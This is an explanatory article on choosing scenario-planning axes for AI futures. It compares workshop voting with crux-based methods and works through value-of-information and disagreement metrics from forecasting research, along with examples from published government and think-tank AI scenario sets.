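# Choosing the axes of AI scenarios from expert disagreements

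## What scenario axes are and how they are usually chosen

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future by describing several ways events might go and checking plans against each one. Companies and governments use it for questions that reach a decade or more ahead, such as energy supply or climate policy, and people who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use it too. The scenarios in a set differ along a few uncertain dimensions, called axes, and the choice of axes affects what readers can learn from the set. For example, if the writers of an AI scenario set choose the speed of technical progress and the degree of international cooperation, readers will learn what happens when those two vary, but little about what happens if AI systems turn out to be easy or hard to control.

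Most groups choose their axes by discussion and voting in a workshop. A rival approach starts from the questions on which informed people disagree.

### Scenarios, forecasts and axes

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability attached, whereas a scenario only describes what could happen. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* defines a scenario as a consistent and plausible picture of a possible future that informs a policy debate. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, collects the tests that planners apply, which do not include likelihood. Each scenario should be possible, avoid contradicting itself, bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, so four versions of one base case would fail.

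Planners accept this loss of precision because forecasts tend to fail when they are most needed. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for civil servants from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), explains why. An analyst can get high, medium and low outcomes from a forecasting model by changing an assumption such as economic growth, but the model keeps the workings of the whole system fixed, and over a long period those may change.

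An axis is an uncertain factor with a named extreme at each end. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives the pace of AI adoption as an example, with "Rapid, equitable adoption" at one end and "Slow, uneven adoption" at the other. Two axes at right angles make a grid of four boxes, each holding one scenario.

### The two-by-two workshop

That grid is the most familiar form of scenario planning. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found 23 variations of scenario technique in eight categories, and complained that the grid was so dominant that most practitioners did not know the others existed. The GO-Science version, which runs over two workshops, is a good example because the office publishes timed worksheets for it.

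1. **List the driving forces.** The group starts from an agreed question about the future. Participants write down whatever is driving change, one force to a sticky note, and prompt themselves with six headings: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. The worksheet *Driver Mapping* (2024) allots 30 to 45 minutes to this and recommends short phrases with a direction in them, so "Sustained economic growth in China" is better than "The Economy".
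2. **Rate each force for importance and uncertainty.** Small groups place their notes on a grid. The vertical scale is importance to the policy area and the horizontal scale is how certain the outcome is. Forces that are important and certain call for action now. Those that are important and uncertain are "critical uncertainties", the raw material for scenarios. Each group then marks three to five top-priority forces with coloured dots.
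3. **Take the top two.** The second workshop, which the worksheet *Scenarios* (2024) sets out, begins with at least ten critical uncertainties. Participants restate each as a line between two opposite outcomes and sort the lines into two categories, for instance technological and social. Everyone votes for the most significant line in each category.
4. **Cross them.** The two winners become the axes of the grid. In the worksheet's sample, one axis runs from a short pandemic to a long one, and the other from cross-border collaboration to nationalism.
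5. **Write the four stories.** Groups spend about 15 minutes on each box, asking how work, politics or daily life would differ from today. They give each future a name, and somebody writes up the narratives afterwards.

The two workshops together take a little under six hours. The choice of axes takes 45 to 60 minutes of that.

GO-Science used the method to explore how British society might change by 2050 as the country cuts its greenhouse gas emissions. One axis was social cohesion and trust in institutions, and the other was growth and technological progress. Each axis combined several uncertainties. The first included whether businesses accept strict emissions targets, whether households share their homes and whether people trust what the government tells them. An axis can therefore represent one uncertain event or several that a group has decided to treat as moving together.

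### Where the method came from

The formal use of scenarios goes back to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, where analysts in the late 1950s described states of the world in which to compare weapons systems and military strategies. Herman Kahn, its best-known scenario writer, later applied the approach to wider questions. The corporate use of scenarios developed at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell under Pierre Wack. Harvard Business Review (2013) credits Wack and his colleague Edward Newland with defining the practice there.

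Wack's own history of scenario work, *Scenarios* (1985), is awkward for users of the two-by-two grid. In about 1970, planners at Shell's French company in effect built such a grid. They crossed two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured national firms, to get four scenarios. Wack concluded that "simply combining obvious uncertainties did not help much with decision making". Each scenario pointed to an obvious strategy, and the strategies conflicted. A first set for Shell's top management, with four scenarios built around taxes on oil, economic growth and competing fuels, also gave the managers nothing they could act on.

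Wack's team then studied the oil-producing countries one at a time, comparing each one's reserves with its ability to spend the income, and concluded that no country had ample amounts of both. The countries with the most oil would therefore have little reason to pump as much as the West wanted. Wack came to treat a sharp price rise as a "predetermined element", something already on its way whose consequences had yet to appear, rather than as one of several possibilities. Only its timing, its size and the reactions to it remained uncertain. In September 1972 the planners gave managers one family of scenarios in which supply broke down and another in which it held. The "three-miracles" scenario, in the second family, was meant to show managers how many unlikely things their current plans required.

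The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the planners had projected. By Wack's account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the scenarios in the months after the presentations. Wack ran the project and had no comparison group, but the admission was against his own interest. The low uptake led him to change the goal from producing a document that would look good in hindsight to changing the mental model that managers used when they made decisions.

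The grid spread through books and consultancies. Bishop and colleagues trace it to Wack and credit Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* (1991) and Kees van der Heijden's *Scenarios* (1996) with popularising it, while Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, name Ogilvy as the developer of the "axes of uncertainty" approach. Wack's article partly supports both accounts, since he drew such a grid early on but his later sets had other shapes. Van der Heijden kept Wack's emphasis on the people using the scenarios, writing that "[f]orecasting produces answers, but scenario planning had made people ask the crucial questions" (quoted in WikiEducator's *A brief history*). In 1995 Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher, recommended scenario planning to business readers as a correction for overconfidence and tunnel vision. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that it corrects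 such biases as mixed.

### Where judgement enters

Participants in the standard workshop judge which forces exist, how much each matters and how uncertain it is, without measuring any of these. Their answers depend on some choices that rarely appear in the finished report.

The choice of axes depends partly on who attends the workshop. GO-Science suggests at least six people for listing forces and at least eight to twelve for building scenarios, and warns that a group may not have encountered a wide enough range of forces. It recommends bringing in outside experts and preparing a list in advance, but someone still has to choose the experts and write the list. In 1972, Shell's managers shared the view that demand for oil would grow steadily and the company would drill, refine and ship to meet it. A workshop made up only of those managers would probably have treated continued supply as certain.

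The wording of an axis matters as much, because a single axis can bundle several separate questions. UNDP's example axis combines speed with fairness, so it has no place for a future in which AI spreads rapidly and unevenly, which many people would call the most likely one. The pandemic axis in the *Scenarios* worksheet has a similar fault. Its short end includes decisive governments and fast vaccines, and its long end includes disorganised governments and slow vaccines. Bundled axes make for vivid stories, but they rely on an unstated assumption, which no one has voted on, that the bundled things go together.

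Somebody then has to combine the ratings. GO-Science does this with dots and discussion. The Center for Scenario Planning, a research unit of the consultancy Roland Berger, has stakeholders score each factor from one to ten for potential impact and for uncertainty. Averaging such scores can hide disagreement. If five people give a factor ten for impact and five give it two, the average is six, the same as if all ten had given it six.

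Uncertainty scores can be more misleading, because they measure how unsure each person feels rather than how much people disagree. Suppose the factor is whether AI companies will keep their safety promises under competitive pressure, and five participants are sure they will while five are sure they won't. All ten rate the uncertainty as low, so the factor lands at the certain end of the grid and is dropped from the scenario exercise. A group that discusses the factors while sorting them would probably notice the disagreement.

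The sorting rule in step 3 keeps the axes independent, which makes for contrasting stories, but it also takes exactly one axis from each category. If the two most important uncertainties about AI are both technical, one of them is dropped in favor of the most important social uncertainty. Bishop and colleagues call it "devilishly hard" to capture the future's uncertainties in two dimensions. The older technique of morphological analysis allows any number of dimensions, but five dimensions with three possible states each give 243 combinations, far more than anyone will write up or read.

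Axes also don't reliably settle disagreements among the people building the scenarios. In theory, they bring divergent views of the future into one shared structure. *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006) reports a two-year study of professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, which did not find this alignment. Instead, the futurists used the axes in three different ways side by side, as a backbone, a building scaffold or a foundation. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, likewise found that planners of the same school read the grid in two distinct ways. This evidence covers only one institute and one school of practice, but it is enough to doubt that people who agree on two axes also agree on what the axes are for.

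### Cruxes and the rival proposal

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. In debates about AI, the larger question is often whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Suppose Ana puts the chance of that by 2100 at 20 per cent and Ben puts it at 1 per cent. Ana would drop to 5 per cent if she learned that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, would take decades. Ben would rise to 10 per cent if he learned that it would take months. The speed of takeoff is then a crux for both of them. Whether AI will write good novels would not be a crux, even if they disagreed about it, if learning the answer would change neither estimate.

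The word "crux" spread in this sense through "double crux", a conversation technique that the Center for Applied Rationality, a training nonprofit, taught in its workshops in the 2010s. Two people who disagree look for a question whose answer could change either person's mind, and argue about that question instead.

A disagreement map applies the idea to more than two people. It is a diagram or ranked list showing which questions divide informed people and how those questions connect. These people may be AI specialists or superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The proposal is to draw scenario axes from such a map by finding the questions on which these people most disagree, keeping those whose answers would change beliefs or decisions, and naming the two ends of each axis after the rival answers. The result is a crux-based axis, as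 opposed to a workshop-chosen axis, which participants pick by vote.

This proposal combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that crux-based axes are better grounded, and there is a reasonable case for it. Another team can put the same questions to another panel and see whether the same disagreements appear, whereas a workshop leaves little record to test. A crux also has to connect to a larger question, which should exclude topics that are merely fashionable.

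However, a disagreement map can only show disputes among the people the researchers consulted. If they all share a mistake, as Shell's managers did, the map will show no dispute where an axis is most needed. Wack's work also suggests that some apparent uncertainties disappear when studied. A dispute that six months of research could settle is worth researching, but it makes a poor axis for scenarios meant to last ten years.

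The second claim, that crux-based axes lead to better decisions, doesn't follow from the first. Ana and Ben's dispute over takeoff strongly affects their estimates of catastrophe, but a health ministry deciding whether to train doctors to check AI diagnoses might well do the same thing whichever of them is right. An axis can also be useful when experts agree about it. If everyone thinks a proposed licensing law for AI has an even chance of passing, the law won't appear on any map of disagreements, yet it could be the most useful axis for a company deciding where to build a data centre. Finding that different panels name the same cruxes would support the first claim but not the second. Testing the second would require giving crux-based scenarios to one group of decision-makers and workshop scenarios to another, then judging their decisions.

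## Three ways to score a candidate axis

As the examples of the health ministry and the licensing law suggest, a question can be worth using as an axis because informed people disagree about it, because its answer would change their beliefs about a larger question, or because its answer would change which decision is best. A team that scores the same list of candidates in all three ways can end up with three different grids.

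The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has developed measures for beliefs and for disagreements. They appear in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which examines why AI specialists and superforecasters differ so much about the danger from AI. The measure for decisions comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty.

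### How far an answer would move one person

Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects their belief about a larger question to change when they learn the answer to a smaller one. FRI calls the larger question the ultimate question, or U, which in its study was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate VOI with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives U a 20 per cent chance, so P(U) = 20%. The candidate crux, C, is that AI systems will, by 2030, show behaviour aimed at copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Alice gives C a 35 per cent chance. If C happens, she will raise her estimate of U to 28 per cent, so P(U|C), the probability of U given C, is 28%.

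Those three numbers fix a fourth. Alice's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

20% = 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × P(U|not C)

So P(U|not C) is 15.7 per cent. In the study itself, the researchers asked participants for the first three numbers and calculated the fourth.

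To turn these movements into a score, FRI uses the logarithmic score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Suppose C happens and Alice now believes 28 per cent. If she went on announcing 20 per cent, she would expect a score of −0.2655 (with logarithms in base 10). If she announced 28 per cent, she would expect −0.2575. The difference, 0.0080, is what the news is worth to her. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it has a general formula:

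KL(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

The move down from 20 to 15.7 per cent is worth 0.0027 by the same formula. VOI is the average of the two, weighted by Alice's chances of getting each answer:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045

Information theory reaches the same number by another route. The mutual information of two events measures how far their joint probabilities depart from what they would be if the events had nothing to do with each other. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, a blog post on work with Rajashree Agrawal, defines the importance of a crux in this way. Alice's forecasts imply four joint probabilities:

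| Outcome | Alice's forecasts | If C and U were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| C and U both happen | 9.8% | 7% |
| Only C happens | 25.2% | 28% |
| Only U happens | 10.2% | 13% |
| Neither happens | 54.8% | 52% |

Multiplying Alice's probability in each row by the logarithm of its ratio to the last column gives 0.01432, −0.01153, −0.01075 and 0.01248, which again add up to 0.0045. The totals always match if the forecasts are consistent, because P(C) appears on both sides of each ratio and cancels, leaving the VOI formula. Molly's published code uses base-10 logarithms but labels the output as bits. In bits, the answer would be 0.015.

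A VOI of 0.0045 is easier to interpret as a share of the maximum possible score. That maximum is the entropy of U, which measures Alice's total uncertainty about it. For a 20 per cent estimate, the entropy is −0.2 × log 0.2 − 0.8 × log 0.8, or 0.217, and a question that settled U outright would score exactly that. Percent of maximum (POM) is the VOI divided by this entropy, so here it is 0.0045 ÷ 0.217, or 2.08 per cent. Alice should therefore expect the answer to remove about a fiftieth of her uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues note that highly ranked cruxes among the study's more worried participants had similar scores.

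The fiftieth is an average over both answers. If C happens, Alice moves from 20 towards 50 per cent and becomes less sure about U, so her entropy rises from 0.217 to 0.258. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), another FRI paper, equates the KL divergence for a "yes" answer with the fall in entropy that follows it, but the two are equal only when averaged over both answers.

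POM matters most when people start from very different places. A person who gives U a 0.1 per cent chance has a ceiling of 0.0034, about a seventieth of the ceiling for someone at 25 per cent. Such a person can't consistently expect large changes of mind either. At 0.1 per cent, the chance of ever rising above 1 per cent can be at most one in ten, or the average would no longer come out right. Rosenberg and colleagues give two sets of forecasts that show the effect:

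- One person starts at 25 per cent. A crux with a 20 per cent chance of happening would take her to 6.2 per cent if it happened and 29.7 per cent if it didn't. Her VOI is 0.0127 and her POM about 5 per cent.
- Another starts at 1 per cent. A crux with the same chance would take him to 3.37 per cent or 0.41 per cent. His VOI is 0.0023 and his POM about 9.5 per cent.

Her crux is more than five times as informative as his by raw VOI, but his is nearly twice as informative as hers by POM.

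POM suits teams that want small probabilities to count. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18 per cent. The logarithm alone doesn't rank the changes that way, since the KL divergence is 0.00017 for the small change and 0.0015, nearly nine times as much, for the larger one. The small change scores higher only when the divergence is divided by the entropy, which gives about 4.9 per cent against 0.8 per cent.

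VOI weights events by likelihood, so it gives low scores to events that people think improbable but would find very alarming. FRI calls these "red flags". The sceptical participants in its study, for instance, would have raised their median estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent if AI systems caused two escalating disasters by 2030. They gave that about a 0.2 per cent chance, so the question scored close to zero. An emergency planner might still want to use it as an axis.

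VOI is also specific to one person, so a team has to combine many scores into one ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues rank questions by the median participant's VOI, while McCaslin and colleagues use the mean POM. Suppose five panellists give a question POM scores of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 24 per cent. The median is zero and the mean is 5 per cent, so a team using the median would discard the question and a team using the mean would put it near the top. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean by arguing that, in a very small sample, an outlier may represent a real faction in the wider population. That is a good reason to use the mean to find axes, since a scenario set should have room for a view that a fifth of informed people hold. However, using the mean also allows one careless answer to distort the ranking.

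### How far an answer would close a disagreement

The simplest way to measure disagreement about a question is to compare the probabilities people give it. One question in the FRI study was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030. The median participant in the more worried group gave it 80 per cent and the median sceptic 10 per cent, the widest gap between the two medians on any of the study's questions. Yet its median VOI was zero in both groups, so the typical member of either group would have learned nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the answer. Participants spent at most ten minutes on this forecast, but the result looks robust. When the researchers randomly redrew their sample many times, the question was less informative than its neighbours in the ranking every time.

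Groups can also agree on the probability of an event that would greatly change one group's forecast. Both groups gave a median probability of 5 per cent to a theoretical solution to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) by 2030. The median worried participant would have put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent with such a solution and about 24 per cent without it. A search for questions on which the groups disagreed would have missed this one.

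Value of discrimination (VOD) addresses a different disagreement, the one over U. It is how much two people would, on average, narrow or widen their disagreement about U by learning the answer to C. FRI measures the gap between two estimates, a and b, by taking the KL divergence in both directions:

gap(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

The two terms are what the person at b would gain in score by switching to a if a is right, and what the person at a would gain by switching to b if b is right. The sum simplifies to the difference between the estimates multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, where the odds of p are p ÷ (1 − p). VOD is then the present gap minus the average gap after the answer:

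VOD = gap now − [P(C) × gap if C + P(not C) × gap if not C]

The two people have different values of P(C), so the formula needs a compromise value. FRI uses the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product of the two odds.

In the report's example, another Alice gives U a 1 per cent chance and a Bob gives it 40 per cent. C is whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030. Alice and Bob agree about what such growth would mean for U, since both would raise their probability of U to 90 per cent if it happened and lower it to below 1 per cent if it didn't (about 0.1 per cent for Alice and 0.7 for Bob). But they disagree about whether it will happen, which Alice gives a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives 44 per cent.

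The gap is now 0.39 × log(0.667 ÷ 0.0101), or 0.710. It falls to zero if the growth happens and to 0.005 if it doesn't. Alice's odds on C are 0.0101 and Bob's are 0.786. The square root of their product is 0.089, which is a probability of 8.2 per cent. The average gap afterwards is therefore 0.918 × 0.005, or just under 0.005, and the VOD is 0.705. Dividing the VOD by the present gap gives the POM for VOD, which is 99.3 per cent.

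On average, the answer to a question with a positive VOD (a convergent crux) would bring the two people closer, and the answer to one with a negative VOD (a divergent crux) would move them further apart.

VOD can be high even when VOI is zero for one of the two people. The FRI report's appendix describes a second pair, who disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at all tasks, will arrive. One is 99 per cent sure that it will and puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent whether or not it does. The other puts the chances of AGI and of catastrophe at 1 per cent each, but would raise the chance of catastrophe to 60 per cent if AGI arrived. Their gap is now about 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and grow to about 1.5 if it didn't. The compromise probability of AGI is 50 per cent, so the VOD is about 0.52, or 40 per cent of the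 present gap. The question has no VOI for the first person because her estimate of catastrophe would not change either way. It is a convergent crux only because the second person would adopt her estimate if AGI arrived.

That example also shows a weakness in the compromise probability. The formula gives AGI a 50 per cent chance, as would an outsider who trusted both members of the pair equally, but neither member believes that. Each expects the answer that fits their own view.

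An invented case shows how a divergent crux works. Chloe puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Dev puts it at 10, and both give a strict AI law an even chance of passing. Chloe thinks governments would pass such a law only after something had gone badly wrong, so her estimate would rise to 30 per cent if it passed and fall to 10 if it didn't. Dev thinks the law would work, so his estimate would fall to 5 per cent if it passed and rise to 15 if it didn't. Their gap is 0.035 now. It would be 0.228 with the law and 0.010 without it, an average of 0.119, so the VOD is −0.084. The law has positive VOI for both of them. But if a scenario team made it an axis, Chloe would read the "law passes" scenarios as the dangerous ones and Dev would read them as the safe ones. The team would do better to ask why the law passed and build the axis on that.

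### Whether an answer would change a decision

Decision value is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the person making it knew the answer first. The lecture *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) uses a standard example in which there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, carrying an umbrella costs 5 whatever the weather, and getting caught without one costs 50. Without a forecast, the best choice is to carry the umbrella, at a cost of 5. Someone who knew the weather in advance would carry it only on rainy days, at an average cost of 1.50, so knowing the weather is worth 3.50.

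The same arithmetic can rank two cruxes in the opposite order from the one a panel would choose. In the invented payoffs below, an agency chooses between plan X and plan Y for each crux. The plans differ from one crux to the other, and higher numbers are better.

| What turns out to be the case | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Crux A true | 10 | 6 |
| Crux A false | 4 | 0 |
| Crux B true | 0 | 8 |
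| Crux B false | 10 | 5 |

Half the panel gives crux A a 10 per cent probability and half gives it 90 per cent. But X beats Y by 4 points whether A is true or false, so the agency should choose X without waiting to find out, and the decision value of A is zero at any probability.

The panel nearly agrees on crux B, with estimates from 25 to 35 per cent. At 30 per cent, plan X is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 and plan Y is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9, so without further information the agency picks X. If it could learn the answer first, it would pick Y when B is true and X when B is false, and expect 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. The decision value of B is the difference, 2.4. A team would build its axis on A if it ranked cruxes by disagreement, but on B if it ranked them by decision value.

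Crux B's value remains substantial across the panel's range, rising from 2.0 at 25 per cent to 2.8 at 35. It would peak at about 38 per cent, the threshold at which X and Y are equally good. Disagreement within a panel matters if the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If half the panel said 20 per cent and half said 60, the two halves would recommend different plans. A map of disagreements does not include the threshold, so the agency cannot tell from the map alone which disagreements matter to its decision.

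VOI is the decision value for someone whose only choice is what probability of U to announce and whose only payoff is the logarithmic score. Every change of belief changes that person's best choice, so every informative question has some value. Most planners choose among a few distinct options, and their beliefs can change a lot without changing which option is best.

This weakens McCaslin and colleagues' argument for scoring questions by VOI, which is that if an ultimate question bears strongly on present policy, the events leading up to it must also be relevant to policy, in proportion to how likely they are and how strongly they are connected with it. That is a fair approximation when the policy response scales with the risk, as a research budget might, but not when the response is the same across a wide range of risk. One of the sceptics in the earlier FRI study held that a 1 per cent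 chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity should draw the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both are far too high. If that is right, most of the questions that separate the two groups have little decision value for a government, however high their VOD.

Scenario planners also rarely learn an answer for certain. They watch for signs that one end of an axis is becoming more likely, and the signs can mislead. Decision analysts therefore work out the best decision after each possible result of a test. As de Neufville explains in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a test with five possible results needs five revised sets of probabilities and a best choice for each. Suppose an early indicator of crux B gives the right reading four times out of five. The agency would switch to Y on a "true" reading and stay with X on a "false" one, which would raise its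 expected value from 7 to 8.22. The gain of 1.22 is about half the value of knowing for certain. An axis with high decision value is therefore less useful if nobody can tell, before the decision is due, which end is becoming more likely.

The main drawback of decision value is that somebody has to specify a decision, list the options and put a payoff on each outcome. Two organisations with different options will get different rankings from the same forecasts. That is acceptable for a ministry writing scenarios for its own use. But a published AI scenario set has thousands of readers with no plan in common, so its writers have good reason to score questions against a shared ultimate question instead.

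### Cause or signal

VOI and VOD both depend on conditional forecasts, which can be interpreted in two ways. The FRI study asked participants for the probability of catastrophe "Conditional on this question resolving positively (by 2030)". A participant could read this as a causal question and estimate how much the event itself would raise or lower the risk, with everything else held equal, or could treat the event as a signal of the kind of world it would probably have happened in.

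Rosenberg and colleagues judged from the written explanations that most participants treated the event they were asked about as a signal. One worried participant lowered their estimate of the risk when asked about a year of economic growth above 15 per cent, reasoning that humanity would by then have survived a year with extremely capable AI. The growth itself would not have made anyone safer. McCaslin and colleagues did not require causal links in their question trees either, and did not ask their interviewees about causes.

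The FRI report's own example is regulation. A set of AI rules might reduce risk, but the fact that the government passed them could be a sign that AI had developed in alarming ways. Invented numbers show how far apart the two readings can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and the law halves the risk in both:

| World | Chance the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
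|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Calm | 20% | 1% | 2% |

If the law passes, we are probably in the dangerous world, and the risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2 per cent. If it doesn't pass, the risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.6 per cent. So a forecaster who believes that the law halves the risk in both worlds will, if consistent, report a higher risk with the law than without it. A minister who took this to mean that the law raises the risk would oppose it, even though it reduces the risk.

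The two readings can also make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. Suppose a second forecaster has the same beliefs but reads the question as holding everything else equal. She calculates the risk with the law as 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.5 per cent, while her colleague says 8.2 per cent. Both start from an overall risk of 6.9 per cent, so she appears to think the law lowers the risk and he appears to think it raises it. Their VOD would be negative, and a researcher would wrongly record a divergent crux.

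Scenario writers can use an axis based on signals to help planners recognise which future is arriving, but they need one based on causes to show what a policy would achieve. The scenarios should also reflect how the panel made its forecasts. If the panel's forecast for "law passes" treated the law as a sign of trouble, the scenario at that end of the axis should include the trouble.

Some signals make poor axes even if they score well. Among questions due by 2030 in the FRI study, the highest-scoring one for both groups was whether people on their own side would change their minds about the risk. This is a sensible answer, since those people would presumably have a reason for changing their minds, but anyone writing a scenario in which forecasters have become more worried still has to explain what worried them.

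### Whose questions?

Every score so far takes the list of questions as given. Molly argues that people often disagree because they divide the world into different basic concepts, which she calls primitives. In her example, Arjun thinks in terms of "institutional competence", while Bernice thinks separately about how well the government would handle crisis A and crisis B. Once Arjun has answered a question about one crisis, he finds the question about the other almost redundant, but Bernice finds both essential. Molly suggests having each of them forecast on the other's questions and starting the discussion there, instead of imposing one set on both.

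Redundancy matters for axes because VOI scores can't simply be added. Two questions could each remove 5 per cent of Arjun's uncertainty but barely more than 5 per cent together. If a team crosses the two top-scoring questions, two boxes of the grid may be very unlikely. Suppose Arjun gives each question an even chance of either answer and thinks the answers will match 95 per cent of the time. The two mixed boxes, which are half the scenarios, then have a probability of only 2.5 per cent each. Bernice might find all four boxes of the same grid plausible.

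A team can check this by asking forecasters about combinations of answers. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants for forecasts that depended on several questions at once. McCaslin and colleagues did, for four top-scoring questions, which meant 16 combinations of yes and no. They considered the task so laborious that they gave it only to their sceptical superforecasters. A team that needs two axes could ask about only four combinations, one for each box of the grid.

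Scoring by VOI also encourages the bundling that spoils many workshop axes. McCaslin and colleagues think that most of the highest-value questions are probably conjunctive, joining several conditions with "and" or "or", because an informative question usually becomes a little more informative when joined to another. Ten of the 25 alignment questions from their interviews combined themes. One question from the wider set joined large-scale deaths caused by AI to an ineffectual response. That question works well as a warning sign, but as an axis it has the same fault as the pandemic axis in the GO-Science worksheet, because a future with many deaths and a strong response has no clear place on it. A team can split such a question into its parts and score each one before drawing a grid.

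Overlap with U, the ultimate question, distorts the score more. A question such as "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe and will the stock market fall first?" would score well only because it contains U. Molly bans cruxes whose criteria overlap with those of U, and a scenario team should do the same.

An expert's forecasts may also be inconsistent. Molly describes an expert who first gives U 10 per cent, then considers a related event and finds that his conditional forecasts imply 13 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters to revise certain logically impossible answers. Molly's formula accepts inconsistent forecasts, on the grounds that a question must be informative if just considering it changes someone's mind. This helps an expert think, but it muddles the score. If the expert settled on 13 per cent whether or not the event happened, he would learn nothing from the answer,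 yet the formula would still give the question a VOI of 0.002, or 1.4 per cent of his maximum. A team choosing axes should have experts revise their estimate of U before scoring anything.

Even when scores are consistent, they are people's predictions of their own future beliefs. In a session at the Manifest 2023 conference, half the room invented cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and half scored them by forecasting. The judges didn't know which cruxes came from people and which from the language model GPT-3.5, which Molly and her colleague had trained further for the task. On average, they scored the model's cruxes as more informative. Molly calls the tournament very small, and the scores measure only how much the judges expected to learn. Nobody yet knows whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they predict.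 McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this as their questions start to come due in 2030.

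## How published AI scenario sets chose their axes

All three ways of scoring a question need numbers, either forecasts or payoffs. Three teams that published detailed accounts of their work on AI futures collected no such numbers and chose their dimensions through workshops, staff discussion, reading and votes. Their accounts are still useful because they show who made the choice, what each team considered and dropped, and which futures were left out.

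### From a long list to a short one

GO-Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023, in time for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. They cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The full account, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, came out in April 2025. GO-Science consulted over 70 experts from industry, academia and government. According to a companion paper, it worked with more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. GO-Science acknowledges that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives because the project moved quickly.

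Desk research and expert workshops produced 27 uncertain factors, such as the supply of computing power, the interpretability of models and public sentiment. The team clustered these into five "critical uncertainties" and gave each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030:

- Capability runs from gradually improving systems that answer prompts under human oversight to an early form of AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals.
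- Access runs from a few large companies controlling expensive models to many start-ups and open-source developers running cheaper ones.
- Safety runs from reliable safeguards and interpretable models to safeguards that lag behind deployment.
- Use runs from AI embedded in daily life and business to AI that fewer people want.
- Global cooperation runs from shared resources and aligned regulations to rival rules and more conflict.

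GO-Science kept five axes instead of voting for two, as the standard workshop does, but its axes combine separate variables just as much. The "higher use" end of the use axis also has companies telling customers when a product uses AI, governments consulting the public, and the public feeling positive about the technology. A future in which businesses adopt AI quickly and the public resents it therefore doesn't fit anywhere on the axis. GO-Science nevertheless included that future among its five published scenarios, as "AI Disrupts the Workforce", and scored it 3 out of 5 for use.

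The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, avoided most of this bundling in a project that ran from August 2024 to April 2025. Its staff listed 25 factors that could materially change large policy or investment choices, then cut the list to nine that they judged causally independent. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no statement, and most include a threshold. "Automated AI R&D", for example, is true if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. "Powerful open-weight models" is true if anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Readers in 2030 will be able to check that, but they might disagree about whether the world had reached "higher use".

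The think tank tested its long list of factors for "decision relevance", meaning how much a change in a factor would alter strategic choices, such as where to direct billions in AI investment. This is similar to decision value, but the staff assessed it through discussion, without writing down options or payoffs.

The test of causal independence also removed some live disputes. The staff dropped rapid uptake, defined as more than a billion weekly users, because they thought it would depend on how capable and well aligned the systems were and how fiercely developers competed. By treating uptake as a consequence of those factors, they assumed away the view that regulators and cautious managers would slow the adoption of even very capable AI. They also dropped a sudden takeoff because its main effect would be to make misalignment more likely.

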